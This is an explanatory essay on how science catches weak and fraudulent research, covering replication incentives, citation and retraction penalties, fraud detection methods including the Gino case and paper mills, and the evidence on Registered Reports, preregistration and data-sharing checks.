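Actual replication rates are far below one in five. Romero reports that published direct replications, which copy the original design in every respect thought to matter, make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences. In psychology, the team that made the original finding does most of them. If the chance of a check is 1% and the other figures stay the same, the penalty for exposure would have to be the loss of 400 months of work, or more than 33 years, to deter a one-month shortcut. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because colleagues also find faults when they try to build on a result, and famous findings attract more attention than the average paper.

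Romero blames the priority rule, which rewards only the first to make a discovery. Philosophers such as Michael Strevens have defended the rule on the grounds that a second discovery adds nothing to the benefit society gets from the first. Romero replies that this holds only if the first finding is replicable. Reviewers can judge whether a study's methods make a successful replication likely, but they don't repeat the experiment. An author therefore gets the credit before anybody knows whether the finding holds up.

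A researcher who repeats a study and gets the same result has found nothing new and receives little credit. A failed replication should be more newsworthy, but a result that isn't statistically significant is usually inconclusive, so the replicator must persuade reviewers that there is no effect.

The psychologist Daryl Bem's research on extrasensory perception shows how hard it can be to publish a failed replication. In 2011 a leading social psychology journal published nine of his experiments, including one in which people seemed to remember words better if they were going to practise them after the test. Three laboratories repeated one of the experiments and found no such effect. The journal did not publish direct replications, successful or not, so it rejected their paper. A second journal rejected it for the same reason. The first journal later published another team's failed replications,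 but that paper also combined the results of many other attempts.

Replication is also what economists call a public good, because everyone in a field benefits from it whether or not they helped do it. Suppose that exposing a false finding takes 30 days of work and would save 40 researchers two days each. The field would save 80 days in total, but whoever does the work would spend 30 days to save two, so each researcher would rather wait for somebody else to do it.

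In *Policing Epistemic Communities*, Bruner (2013) used a simple game to study scientists who can investigate their peers' findings as well as do their own research. He found that such policing can in many cases keep honesty high. But volunteers need a private reward for policing, and Romero's evidence suggests that the reward for replication in experimental science is small.

### What a failed replication costs the author

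Even rare replication can deter weak work if the consequences of failure are serious enough. The easiest consequence to measure is a loss of citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked up the citations of 80 papers from the three earlier projects in psychology, economics, and Nature and Science. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

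Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results. In prediction markets, where experts bet on whether each study would replicate, the papers they doubted were cited more. But this pattern could arise without leniency, because surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention. Even reviewers who treated every paper alike would let through some unreliable papers that then became famous.

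In a 2024 blog post, Carol Ting and Andrew Gelman object to calling a paper "nonreplicable" on the basis of a single replication that missed a significance threshold. Gelman, a statistician, also points out that the press release claimed such papers were cited "153 times more", when the study had found 153 more citations per paper in total. The citation gap may not be general. Ruben Arslan's *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019) covers 99 studies from the psychology project and shows almost no difference in citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used only the studies from that project that were the subject of prediction markets. Arslan also found that authors whose studies had failed to replicate did not cite their own work significantly less than other authors did.

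For deterrence, whether unreliable papers lose citations after a failed replication matters more than whether they start out with more. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles and estimated that failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. The larger *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) estimates that citations to 228 papers that failed to replicate declined by an average of 14% over 14 years, with the loss growing over time.

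These results can be reconciled. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's estimate also points to a small loss after a failed replication, about one citation a year, but it is too uncertain to rule out no loss. Most likely, a paper that fails to replicate slowly loses some citations, and the smaller studies could not detect this reliably. None of the studies assigned replications at random, so other differences between the papers may account for part of the decline.

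Even a 14% loss of citations is a weak deterrent. If colleagues replicate 1% of papers and careless work makes a replication 25 percentage points more likely to fail, the expected loss from carelessness is 0.035% of the paper's citations, or about one in 3,000. An author's job and reputation may suffer more than their citation count, particularly when a failure becomes well known. But most researchers who cite a failed finding do not mention the failure, so many of the people who judge the author probably haven't heard about it.

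Editors have even less to lose than authors when a result fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy propose printing the responsible editor's name on each paper and asking that editor to comment if this happens.

### Paying people to check

One way to get more replications is to make them someone's main job. Ventura (2022), in *Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications*, models a field with two kinds of specialist. Discovery researchers test new hypotheses, and confirmation researchers test old ones. Each kind competes mainly with its own, so the fewer replicators there are, the more credit each of them gets. If c is the credit for a publication and p the rate at which a researcher publishes, with the subscripts N for new findings and R for replications, the field settles where the share of replicators is:

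cᵣpᵣ / (cₙpₙ + cᵣpᵣ)

In the model, the share of replicators equals the share of credit that the field gives to replication. For one researcher in five to replicate, a field would have to give replication a fifth of its credit. In a later version, reducing the bias against negative results increases the share of replicators, so doing so could raise standards as well as make the published record more balanced.

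In Ventura's model, researchers who do both discovery and replication can displace specialists. Replication may continue, but these researchers can return to discovery whenever it is more rewarding. A salaried replicator doesn't have that reason to stop, so she could provide the continued checking that the inspection game lacks.

SCORE resembled an audit of this kind, but it could not deter weak work because it began in 2019 and tested papers published in 2018 or earlier. To deter weak work, a funder would have to announce an audit before researchers began their studies. If a replication takes as much work as the original study, auditing one paper in five adds 20% to the field's workload.

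Although well funded, SCORE completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, mainly because the others were too expensive to repeat or nobody suitable was available. If researchers can tell which studies auditors are unlikely to repeat, a random audit may push those who cut corners towards expensive or unusual research, where the chance of being checked is close to zero even if the average chance is high. Auditors could counter this by starting with cheaper checks, such as having independent analysts rework the original data. These checks cannot replace replication, however, because the different measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related, according to the Center for Open Science.

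A bounty pays people only when they find an error. In the inspection game, such a reward reduces bad work but can't eliminate it.

Bounties for failed replications would also reward bad replications. If 64% of a set of findings are true, a replicator whose studies have power of 0.8 would see 47% fail and collect a bounty each time. One who saved money by running tiny studies with power of 0.2 would see 85% fail. Bounties are better suited to errors that a third party can confirm, such as a mistake in a calculation or in published code. Even then, someone has to pay for judging the false claims that bounty hunters submit.

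### Choosing what to check

Checkers could achieve more with the same budget if they knew which findings were likely to fail to replicate. Two SCORE teams asked people to forecast whether findings from 3,000 papers would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, and the team treated the prices as probabilities. In repliCATS, small groups held structured discussions of each claim, and the team combined their judgements mathematically.

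The success rates of 76% and 78% that the Center for Open Science gives for the two methods are best cases. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports median accuracies of 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts against, so a single outcome changes the score by almost three percentage points. People can evidently do better than guessing, but the sample is too small to show which method is better.

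Automated forecasts would be much cheaper. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems, including one that ran prediction markets with artificial traders. The systems matched the general distribution of human judgements to a modest degree, but they could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that failed. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) had already criticised a model that had seemed able to predict replication from a paper's text. The model's training data contained duplicate papers, and its predictions tracked features such as writing style, which do not affect whether a finding is true.

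Human forecasts are already accurate enough to help funders find more failures per replication. Suppose that half of all papers would fail to replicate, and that forecasters correctly classify 73% of those that would fail and 73% of those that would not. A funder who replicates 100 papers chosen at random finds about 50 failures, while one who replicates 100 papers that forecasters expect to fail finds about 73. Each failure then costs about a third less to find, and in the inspection game this lower cost also reduces the amount of bad work.

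Targeting replications at papers that forecasters doubt does less to deter authors whose faults forecasters can't see. A forecaster may distrust a surprising claim based on a small sample, but has little reason to doubt a plausible one with tidy statistics, even if the author got it by leaving out the analyses that didn't work. If a funder replicates only suspicious papers, authors will learn to make their papers look sound. Choosing some papers at random would keep those authors at risk of being caught, although the funder would find fewer failures for the same money.

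## Who catches fraud, and what does being caught cost?

Reviewers and forecasters seldom notice competent fabrication. Those who do are often colleagues who have seen the raw data, or readers who check whether a paper's details are consistent with one another.

### How common is fraud?

Daniele Fanelli pooled the available surveys of scientists in 2009 and found that about 2% admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. Up to a third admitted to other questionable research practices. When asked about colleagues, 14% said they knew of falsification. The 2% is probably too low, because people hide misconduct even in anonymous surveys. Several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind, so the 14% doesn't measure how many scientists cheat.

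Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) tried to get franker answers from 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands. When they asked about fraud, a random device that only the respondent could see sometimes determined the answer. No single "yes" could incriminate anyone, and the surveyors could subtract the number of "yes" answers expected by chance. They estimate that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. About half frequently used at least one questionable practice. But only about a fifth of the researchers they invited took part, and when fraud is this rare, respondents who misread the instructions can inflate the estimate.

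Inspecting papers avoids relying on confessions. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of more than 20,000 articles published between 1995 and 2014, which found improperly duplicated images in 3.8% of them. At least half of these cases, or about 2% of all the articles, showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Looking for duplicated images catches only one kind of fraud, and only when the reused image is recognisable. It can also make an author who pasted in the wrong file look guilty.

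The anaesthetist John Carlisle (2021) assessed 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal Anaesthesia, and had a spreadsheet of individual patients' results for 153 of them. He judged that 44% of these 153 contained false data, such as blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another. He found false data in only 2% of the trials without a spreadsheet. The 44% is too high for trials in general, because editors at first requested spreadsheets when they were suspicious, and later from every author in certain countries. It also depends on one person's judgement. The 2% is almost certainly too low, because copied data are hard to detect without a spreadsheet.

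These figures can't be averaged, because surveys count people and inspections count papers. A cautious reading is that a few per cent of researchers have fabricated or falsified something and that questionable practices are many times more common. The rate seems to vary so much between fields and journals that a single figure for all of science would mean little.

### How people find it

Insiders can find out whether an experiment took place. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel fabricated data for years before three junior researchers reported him in 2011. Journals have since retracted more than 50 of his papers, all of which had passed peer review.

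Outsiders have to look for traces of fraud in the published paper. Some compare images by eye or with software. Others search for phrases that no specialist would write, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". These appear when software swaps in synonyms to disguise copied text. Many report what they find on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. By February 2024 the site had comments on 105,325 articles, and Richardson and colleagues note that very few of the comments are positive.

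Some checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a paper reports that 23 people rated their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the mean was 4.28. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 98 gives a mean of 98/23 = 4.26, and a total of 99 gives 99/23 = 4.30. No total gives 4.28, so the paper has misreported the mean, the number of people or the scale.

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported mean of whole-number data is possible given the number of people studied. With 23 people, a mean reported to two decimal places can end in only 23 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so an invented mean has a 77% chance of failing. With 100 people or more, every pair is possible and the test can't detect an invented mean. Brown and Heathers could apply it to 71 psychology papers, and about half contained at least one impossible mean.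 They obtained the data for nine papers and found a reporting error in each, though only three needed extensive corrections. Most such failures are probably slips, so an impossible mean is a good reason to ask for the data but not to accuse anyone.

### The Gino case

Francesca Gino was a prominent behavioural scientist at Harvard Business School who studied dishonesty. Zoé Ziani, a PhD student researching professional networking, began to doubt a 2014 paper by Gino and two co-authors, and concluded that she should not rely on it. According to *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog about Ziani's account, her department then withdrew its support. In her statement, Ziani describes senior people pressing her to keep quiet.

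In 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada, examined several of Gino's studies. They worked with a team of early-career researchers who, according to their *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (2023), have chosen to remain anonymous. That autumn they sent Harvard a short report on four studies.

*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) explains the bloggers' case against the oldest of the four, an experiment on 101 people in a 2012 paper. The experiment had found that people cheated less if they signed an honesty pledge at the top of a form than at the bottom. The spreadsheet listed participants by experimental group and then by number, but several rows were out of order. In the two groups that mattered, the eight suspicious rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates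 formulas, and moving a row doesn't change that order. The bloggers used this record to work out that participant 7, now in the group that signed at the bottom, had once been between participants 3 and 10 in the control group.

Harvard's investigators could also look at earlier versions of the data. For a study published in 2020, they compared the file Gino had posted online with the one on the survey platform. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) describes this comparison and was written after the lawsuit made Harvard's 1,288-page report public. The ratings on the main measure differed for 104 of the 599 participants, in ways that produced the predicted result. One participant had described a networking event as "dirty". This person's ratings were all at the top of the scale on the platform but all at the bottom in the posted file.

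Gino suggested that someone with access to her account might have altered the version on the platform, or that a research assistant had made honest mistakes. Simmons replied that an intruder would have had to replace answers that contradicted participants' own words with answers that matched those words. He was a defendant in her lawsuit when he wrote this, but he posted the data and code so others could check.

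By June 2023 Gino was on administrative leave and Harvard had asked journals to retract three of the four papers. A journal had already retracted the fourth because another study in it contained fabricated data. The bloggers then published their evidence. In August Gino sued them and Harvard for $25 million, as Shin (2023) reports in *Dishonesty expert accused of fraud sues Harvard and watchdog site*. In September 2024 a federal judge, Myong Joun, dismissed her defamation claims, including every claim against the bloggers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Judge Dismisses Gino Lawsuit Defamation Charges*. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, its first such decision since the 1940s according to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Strips Tenure From HBS Superstar Prof Francesca Gino* (2025).

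On 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight claims still before him. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that he stressed he had not decided whether Gino committed misconduct, which she denies. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that she has since challenged his decision on one claim, for breach of contract. Harvard has accused her, in a counterclaim that is still pending, of giving it a falsified dataset in her defence.

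The first sanctions came 11 years after the 2012 paper. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier for the reputation condition, a loss 11 years away counts for less than a third of the same loss today.

The case was also expensive for the people who did the checking. Colleagues raised money for the bloggers' legal costs, according to Data Colada's *Lawsuits* page. In an unrelated case, described on its *Fake data* page, the bloggers received an email that they took to be a possible death threat the day before a post was due in January 2019. They did not publish the post until 2024. In the inspection game, the share of bad work rises in proportion to the cost of a check, so even a failed lawsuit can lower standards by making other people less willing to check.

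### Paper mills and the editors who let them in

A paper mill, which sells authorship of fake or worthless papers, can recruit some of the colleagues, editors and reviewers whom a lone fabricator would have to fool. Richardson and colleagues assembled 32,786 articles that experts suspect came from paper mills. The number of suspected articles doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles and every 15 years for the literature as a whole. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, and Richardson and colleagues concede that fraud could have been widespread all along. Experts think that most paper-mill articles remain undetected.

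The journal PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could test whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted more articles that were later retracted or criticised on PubPeer than chance would explain. They also tested whether those editors repeatedly handled articles by particular authors. They flagged 45 editors, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. About 6% of the articles these editors accepted were later retracted, compared with 0.2% of those accepted by other editors.

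The gap partly reflects how the editors were chosen, because a high number of retractions was one of the reasons for flagging them. A careless editor whom paper mills had learned to target would also look much like a corrupt one. Other findings are harder to explain innocently. Of the 45 editors, 25 had written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group of editors in four countries, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own manuscripts to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted. In a separate investigation described by Pesquisa FAPESP, Nature's journalists found that five editors had handled 15% of the journal's retracted articles.

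Paper mills also adapt when someone acts against them. Databases such as Scopus delist bad journals, and many universities give credit only for articles in listed journals. Richardson and colleagues tracked ARDA, a business that guarantees customers publication in particular journals. It offered 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. One journal it had offered, on HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. A third of the Scopus-listed journals ARDA offered in 2020 were later delisted, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus-listed journals. ARDA then dropped a group of these journals and replaced them with new ones.

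Some research areas attract much more of this business than others. Among closely related topics in RNA biology, correction rates were similar, between 1.5% and 2.5%, which suggests that readers re-examined the topics about equally often. But retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for studies of microRNAs and cancer.

Peer review can't stop a network like the one at PLOS ONE, because it relies on an editor and reviewers who have no stake in the paper. In the earlier calculation, three independent reviewers had a 58% chance of catching an error, but if a colluding editor chooses all three from the same network, the chance is close to zero.

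Reputation fails too, because it depends on people refusing to deal with someone whose work they know to be bad. In a colluding network, the people who know the work is bad benefit from it, and employers outside the network may only count papers. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them or written papers for others. A doctor who needs one paper for a promotion and never plans to write another has almost no reputation as a researcher to lose.

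Public exposure does not reliably lead to a penalty either. Richardson and colleagues found 2,213 articles that each improperly shared images with at least one other, and journals had retracted only 34.1% of them. If retraction is the only penalty and journals retract a third of exposed papers, then deterring a buyer requires a retraction to do them about three times as much harm as the paper did them good, even if readers expose every fake.

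### What a retraction costs

The Retraction Watch database listed more than 63,000 retractions in February 2026, including some for honest mistakes as well as fraud (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026). Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and attributed 67% of the retractions to misconduct, including plagiarism and duplicate publication, and 21% to error.

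A retraction also reduces citations to the author's earlier work. Lu and colleagues (2013) compared authors' earlier papers with closely matched papers by other people. After a retraction, each earlier paper received on average 6.9% fewer citations a year, and the loss reached papers up to a decade old. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found a drop of about 10% in citations to faculty members' earlier, unretracted papers. These losses suggest that reputation works as intended, with colleagues treating a retraction as evidence about the author's other work.

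A loss of 7% to 10% is still small for someone caught fabricating data, but the damage to careers may be larger. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025) found that researchers often stop publishing after a retraction, especially if they have little experience or the retraction attracts wide attention. Those who continue publishing keep and form more collaborations than similar researchers without a retraction. Some who stopped may have been about to leave anyway.

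Lu and colleagues found no loss of citations to earlier work when authors reported the problem themselves. Authors probably come forward mainly when a mistake looks innocent, so confessing might not protect someone who had committed fraud. But the result suggests that colleagues treat authors who correct their own work differently from those whom others have to correct.

This leniency may still be too weak to make honesty the better choice. Suppose an author finds a serious error in one of her papers and has 20 earlier papers, each cited as often as that one. If she reports the error, she loses the citations to that paper. If she stays silent and someone else exposes it, she also loses 6.9% of the citations to the other 20, for a total loss of 2.38 papers' worth. Staying silent therefore loses her fewer citations on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 1/2.38, or 42%, and few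 errors have close to that chance of being exposed.

### Does reputation punish the right people?

A strong reputation may protect researchers instead of holding them to standards. Reviewers judged a paper more favorably when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, and a student who questions a famous professor risks more than the professor does. Jin and colleagues (2019) found that when a team's paper is retracted, famous members lose few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent co-authors lose many, especially if they worked with someone famous. Readers apparently blame the person they know least about when they can't tell who was at fault.

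Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, found that eminent scientists lost more than others if the retraction involved misconduct, and about the same if it was an honest mistake. The two results are compatible if fame protects scientists while blame is uncertain but increases their losses once misconduct is established. However, both studies include only retracted papers, so neither could show whether fame prevents accusations or investigations.

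A second worry is that reputation punishes innocent people. Poets&Quants' *Taking Off The Gag* (2025) quotes the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who argues that Harvard kept Gino from defending herself fully and that people who knew little about the facts rushed to judge her. The bloggers usually ask authors for comments before publishing, but they did not ask Gino, partly because they presumed that Harvard had already vetted the claims. However, Joun found that Harvard had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" for its decision, and the bloggers published enough of their data for others to challenge them. Publishing the evidence gives an innocent author something specific to answer, which a rumour does not.

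Co-authors have less protection. In *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* (2023), the bloggers addressed Gino's 148 co-authors, some of whom were organising an effort to report where the data in their joint papers had come from. They added that, as far as they knew, no co-author had helped collect the data in the four studies. Seadle's *The Many Co-Authors Project* describes how Juliana Schroeder, who had written seven articles with Gino, began collecting the raw data and rerunning the analyses. Such an audit can clear innocent co-authors, but it takes them months. If every paper listed who collected and handled the data, blame would be much easier to assign.

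Harsh treatment can also discourage authors from admitting mistakes. Gelman argues that because publication already brings rewards, public errors should carry some penalty, mainly for those who refuse to correct them. He makes a point of mentioning his own errors, including a false theorem and a paper whose entire empirical section he had to retract because of a miscoded variable. Corrections would be less of a disgrace if they were common, and he also wants journals and newspapers to routinely publish criticism of their articles and link corrections to the people who did the better analysis.

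Post-publication review by readers has an advantage over ordinary peer review because the critics choose the paper themselves and may know more about it than anyone the editor would have found. They also tend to look at papers that other people use. But a paper nobody reads gets no scrutiny, which suits a paper-mill customer who only needs a publication to list on a CV. Readers also can't retract papers themselves. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) mentions a publisher that retracted the last of five papers more than ten years after a group of researchers had reported them.

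Anonymity allows a student to criticise a professor without risking her own career, but it also means that an accuser faces no penalty for a false accusation. PubPeer and similar sites work best for faults that any reader can confirm, such as a duplicated image or an impossible mean. When the evidence is in files that only the author or her university holds, someone with the authority to demand them has to investigate.

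## Does it help to judge methods before results, or to demand data and code?

By the time anyone investigates a suspicious paper, its author has often had the credit for years. Journals can act earlier, so that fewer faults are left to catch later. They can judge a study's methods before anyone knows the results, which means authors gain much less by making a result look stronger than it is. They can also demand data and code, which lets readers see faults that don't show in the paper's text.

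### How a Registered Report works

A Registered Report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results are known. The journal Cortex launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

The authors first submit their research question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can turn down a study that is too small to answer its question, or suggest improvements while the authors can still make them. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* points out that in ordinary review, reviewers see a flawed design only when it is too late to fix. This first stage also puts the hypothesis on record, so the authors can't write one later to fit the data.

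If the study plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. This removes most of the reason to report results selectively. Suppose a researcher tests a false hypothesis with ten independent measures, each with a false-positive rate of 5%. The chance that at least one gives a positive result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If her journal prints only positive results, reporting just the measure that worked raises her chance of publication from 5% to about 40%. If the journal has already accepted her plan, it will publish her paper whether or not any measure gives a positive result.

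While the study is running, the authors can make only minor changes to the plan, and the editor has to approve them, so they can't quietly stop collecting data when the result looks good or drop inconvenient participants. Reviewers then read the finished paper. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), they assess only whether the authors did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly. Authors can still add other analyses if they label them as unplanned.

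Authors who are promised publication whatever the result also have less reason to run the experiment well, and a sloppy experiment often produces a null result. Journals therefore require the work to meet an agreed standard before they publish it, but reviewers at the second stage have only the authors' account of how the study went. The format also delays the start of a study, because researchers can't collect data until the first review is finished. That is a serious drawback for a doctoral student with two years left, or for anyone who fears being scooped.

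### Are the results more believable?

Registered Reports differ most clearly from ordinary papers in how often the results support the hypothesis. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Honest and complete reporting could hardly produce 96% positive results. With power of 0.8, only 80% of studies would give a positive result even if every hypothesis were true. The 44% in Registered Reports is much easier to believe, because the same power and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would produce about that figure if about half of the hypotheses were true. If Registered Reports showed the real success rate of psychologists' hypotheses and selective publication explained the whole gap, ordinary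 journals would be printing only about one in 30 of the negative results that researchers obtained. More likely, some researchers kept analysing their data until they found something positive, so there were fewer negative results to publish.

Parapsychology is an unusual test case because most scientists are confident that its effects don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of honest tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports* (2019) examined 25 Registered Reports and 35 other papers from a parapsychology journal that had used an early version of the format. In the Registered Reports, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in the other papers. The margin of error for the Registered Reports, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes the 5% expected by chance.

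Badly run studies also produce negative results, so fewer positive results need not mean better research. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 353 researchers to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. About half of the comparison papers had the same lead author as a Registered Report, and the rest were on a similar topic in the same journal. Each reviewer rated one paper of each kind, judging the methods before seeing the results. Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for overall quality and for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but the advantage for novelty was slight and could easily have been due to chance. The study's leaders came from the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, though they were open about the limits of their evidence.

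The main limit is that authors choose whether to submit a Registered Report. The format may attract more careful researchers, which would make it look better than it is. Choosing comparison papers by the same lead author partly addresses this, but the same person may save her best-planned study for a Registered Report. Self-selection could also explain some of the negative results. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019) suggests that researchers may register a study when they expect a small effect and want to be sure of publishing it. Or they may register studies mostly in well-established lines of research, where effects are larger.

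Later work has strengthened the evidence for the association but has not established its cause. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary papers. The Registered Reports again supported fewer hypotheses, and their authors shared data and materials more often. She also found that papers with more positive findings received more citations in both formats, so a Registered Report reduces the gain from a positive result but does not eliminate it.

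A randomised trial of Registered Reports would settle the matter, but none seems to have been completed. HigherGov, a database of US government funding, lists a National Science Foundation grant for one. The grant now supports trials of a lighter version, described in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, authors chosen at random submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle if it approves the plan. By the end of May 2025, the seven pilot journals had randomised 24 manuscripts and reached a final decision on five. The main outcome is the time to a decision, so even a much larger trial may reveal little about quality. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), which reviews the evidence in psychology, still calls that evidence limited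 and suggests that the benefits may depend on how well journals conduct the reviews.

### Preregistration that nobody checks

Researchers can also preregister a study, which means posting the plan in a public archive before they see the data. This is much quicker than a Registered Report because no journal has to approve the plan. But no journal has promised to publish the study, so authors still gain from a positive result. The plan restrains them only if somebody compares it with the paper.

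Few researchers who preregister a study seem to follow their plan or fully disclose how they departed from it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal Psychological Science between 2015 and 2017. The journal had not reviewed the plans. Of the 38 plans, 11 were too vague or too hard to identify to compare with the published study. In 24 of the other 27 studies, the researchers had departed from the plan in at least one way that they did not fully disclose. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data.

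Many departures from the plan are harmless, and some improve the study. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and explained this in the paper. But when changes are undisclosed, readers can't tell a practical adjustment from a choice made to rescue the result. Claesen and colleagues also found it difficult to compare plans with papers, partly because authors changed their terminology in between. Most colleagues will skip this check because it takes so much effort and earns so little credit.

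More recent studies in other fields also found many departures from preregistered plans. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that only four of the preregistered papers it assessed, or 28%, had no undisclosed departures. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, studied 2,006 sports science papers published in 2024. Of the 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 had a different one in the plan or none. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45.5% of the preregistered papers and 56.7% of the others, a far smaller gap than the one for Registered Reports.

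In the most careful comparison, *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, leaving out Registered Reports. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, but they did have larger samples, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed. Writing a plan apparently makes researchers think harder about their design, even if it doesn't stop them from departing from it later. Van den Akker and colleagues counted all of a paper's hypotheses, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference between their results suggests that the journal's review and its promise to publish matter more in a Registered Report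 than the existence of a plan.

*A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* (2024) notes that departures from the plan are easier to spot in a Registered Report, because reviewers assess both the plan and the finished paper. They may still miss some. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a study, led by the psychologist Peter Clayson, of 92 published papers on brain-recording research. Only 15 fully matched their plans. The sample mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations, so we can't tell from the overall figure whether Registered Reports did better, or by how much. Clayson thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes, and he does not suspect fraud.

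### Demanding data and code

A reader with the data and code can rerun an analysis in much less time than it takes to repeat a study. In the inspection game, each check took a month and 20% of papers had faults. If data and code cut the time per check to a quarter of that, about a week, and nothing else changed, the share of faulty papers would fall to 5%. This applies only to faults that the data and code can reveal, and it assumes that exposing them earns as much credit as before.

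Most authors have not made such checks possible. Miske and colleagues (2026), who carried out the reproducibility part of the SCORE programme, looked for the data behind 600 of the programme's papers. They were available for only 24%. The researchers then tried to reproduce results from 143 papers, in some cases by rebuilding the dataset from public sources such as census records. The Center for Open Science gives these success rates:

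| What the researchers worked from | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Dataset rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

The low figures for rebuilt datasets are weak evidence against the original authors. Anyone who reconstructs a dataset from a few paragraphs of description has to guess at dozens of small decisions, and one wrong guess can change the answer. But readers of a paper that provides only such a description can neither confirm the result nor show that it is wrong.

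The results for papers with both data and code are more troubling, because these papers were easy to check and yet the reported number could not be reproduced precisely in 23% of cases, or even approximately in 9%. Authors who share may be more careful than those who don't, so the error rate among the rest could be higher. For the same reason, requiring everyone to share would not automatically raise the share of all papers that can be at least approximately reproduced to 91%.

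Researchers who doubt their own analysis have the most reason to keep it private, so voluntary sharing can miss the papers that most need checking. Journals can prevent this by requiring researchers to share their data and code, if they enforce the rule. SCORE found that economics and political science had higher rates of both data availability and reproducibility. The Center for Open Science says many journals in the social and behavioural sciences have tightened their rules since 2018, so newer papers may do better.

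### Rerunning the code before publication

Some journals now check a paper's data and code themselves before publication instead of leaving this to readers. The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, has done this routinely since 2019. Once the editors have conditionally accepted a paper, the authors hand over their data and code. A team under the association's data editor runs the code and compares the output with the paper's tables and figures. If the code fails or the numbers differ, the authors have to fix the problem before the paper appears.

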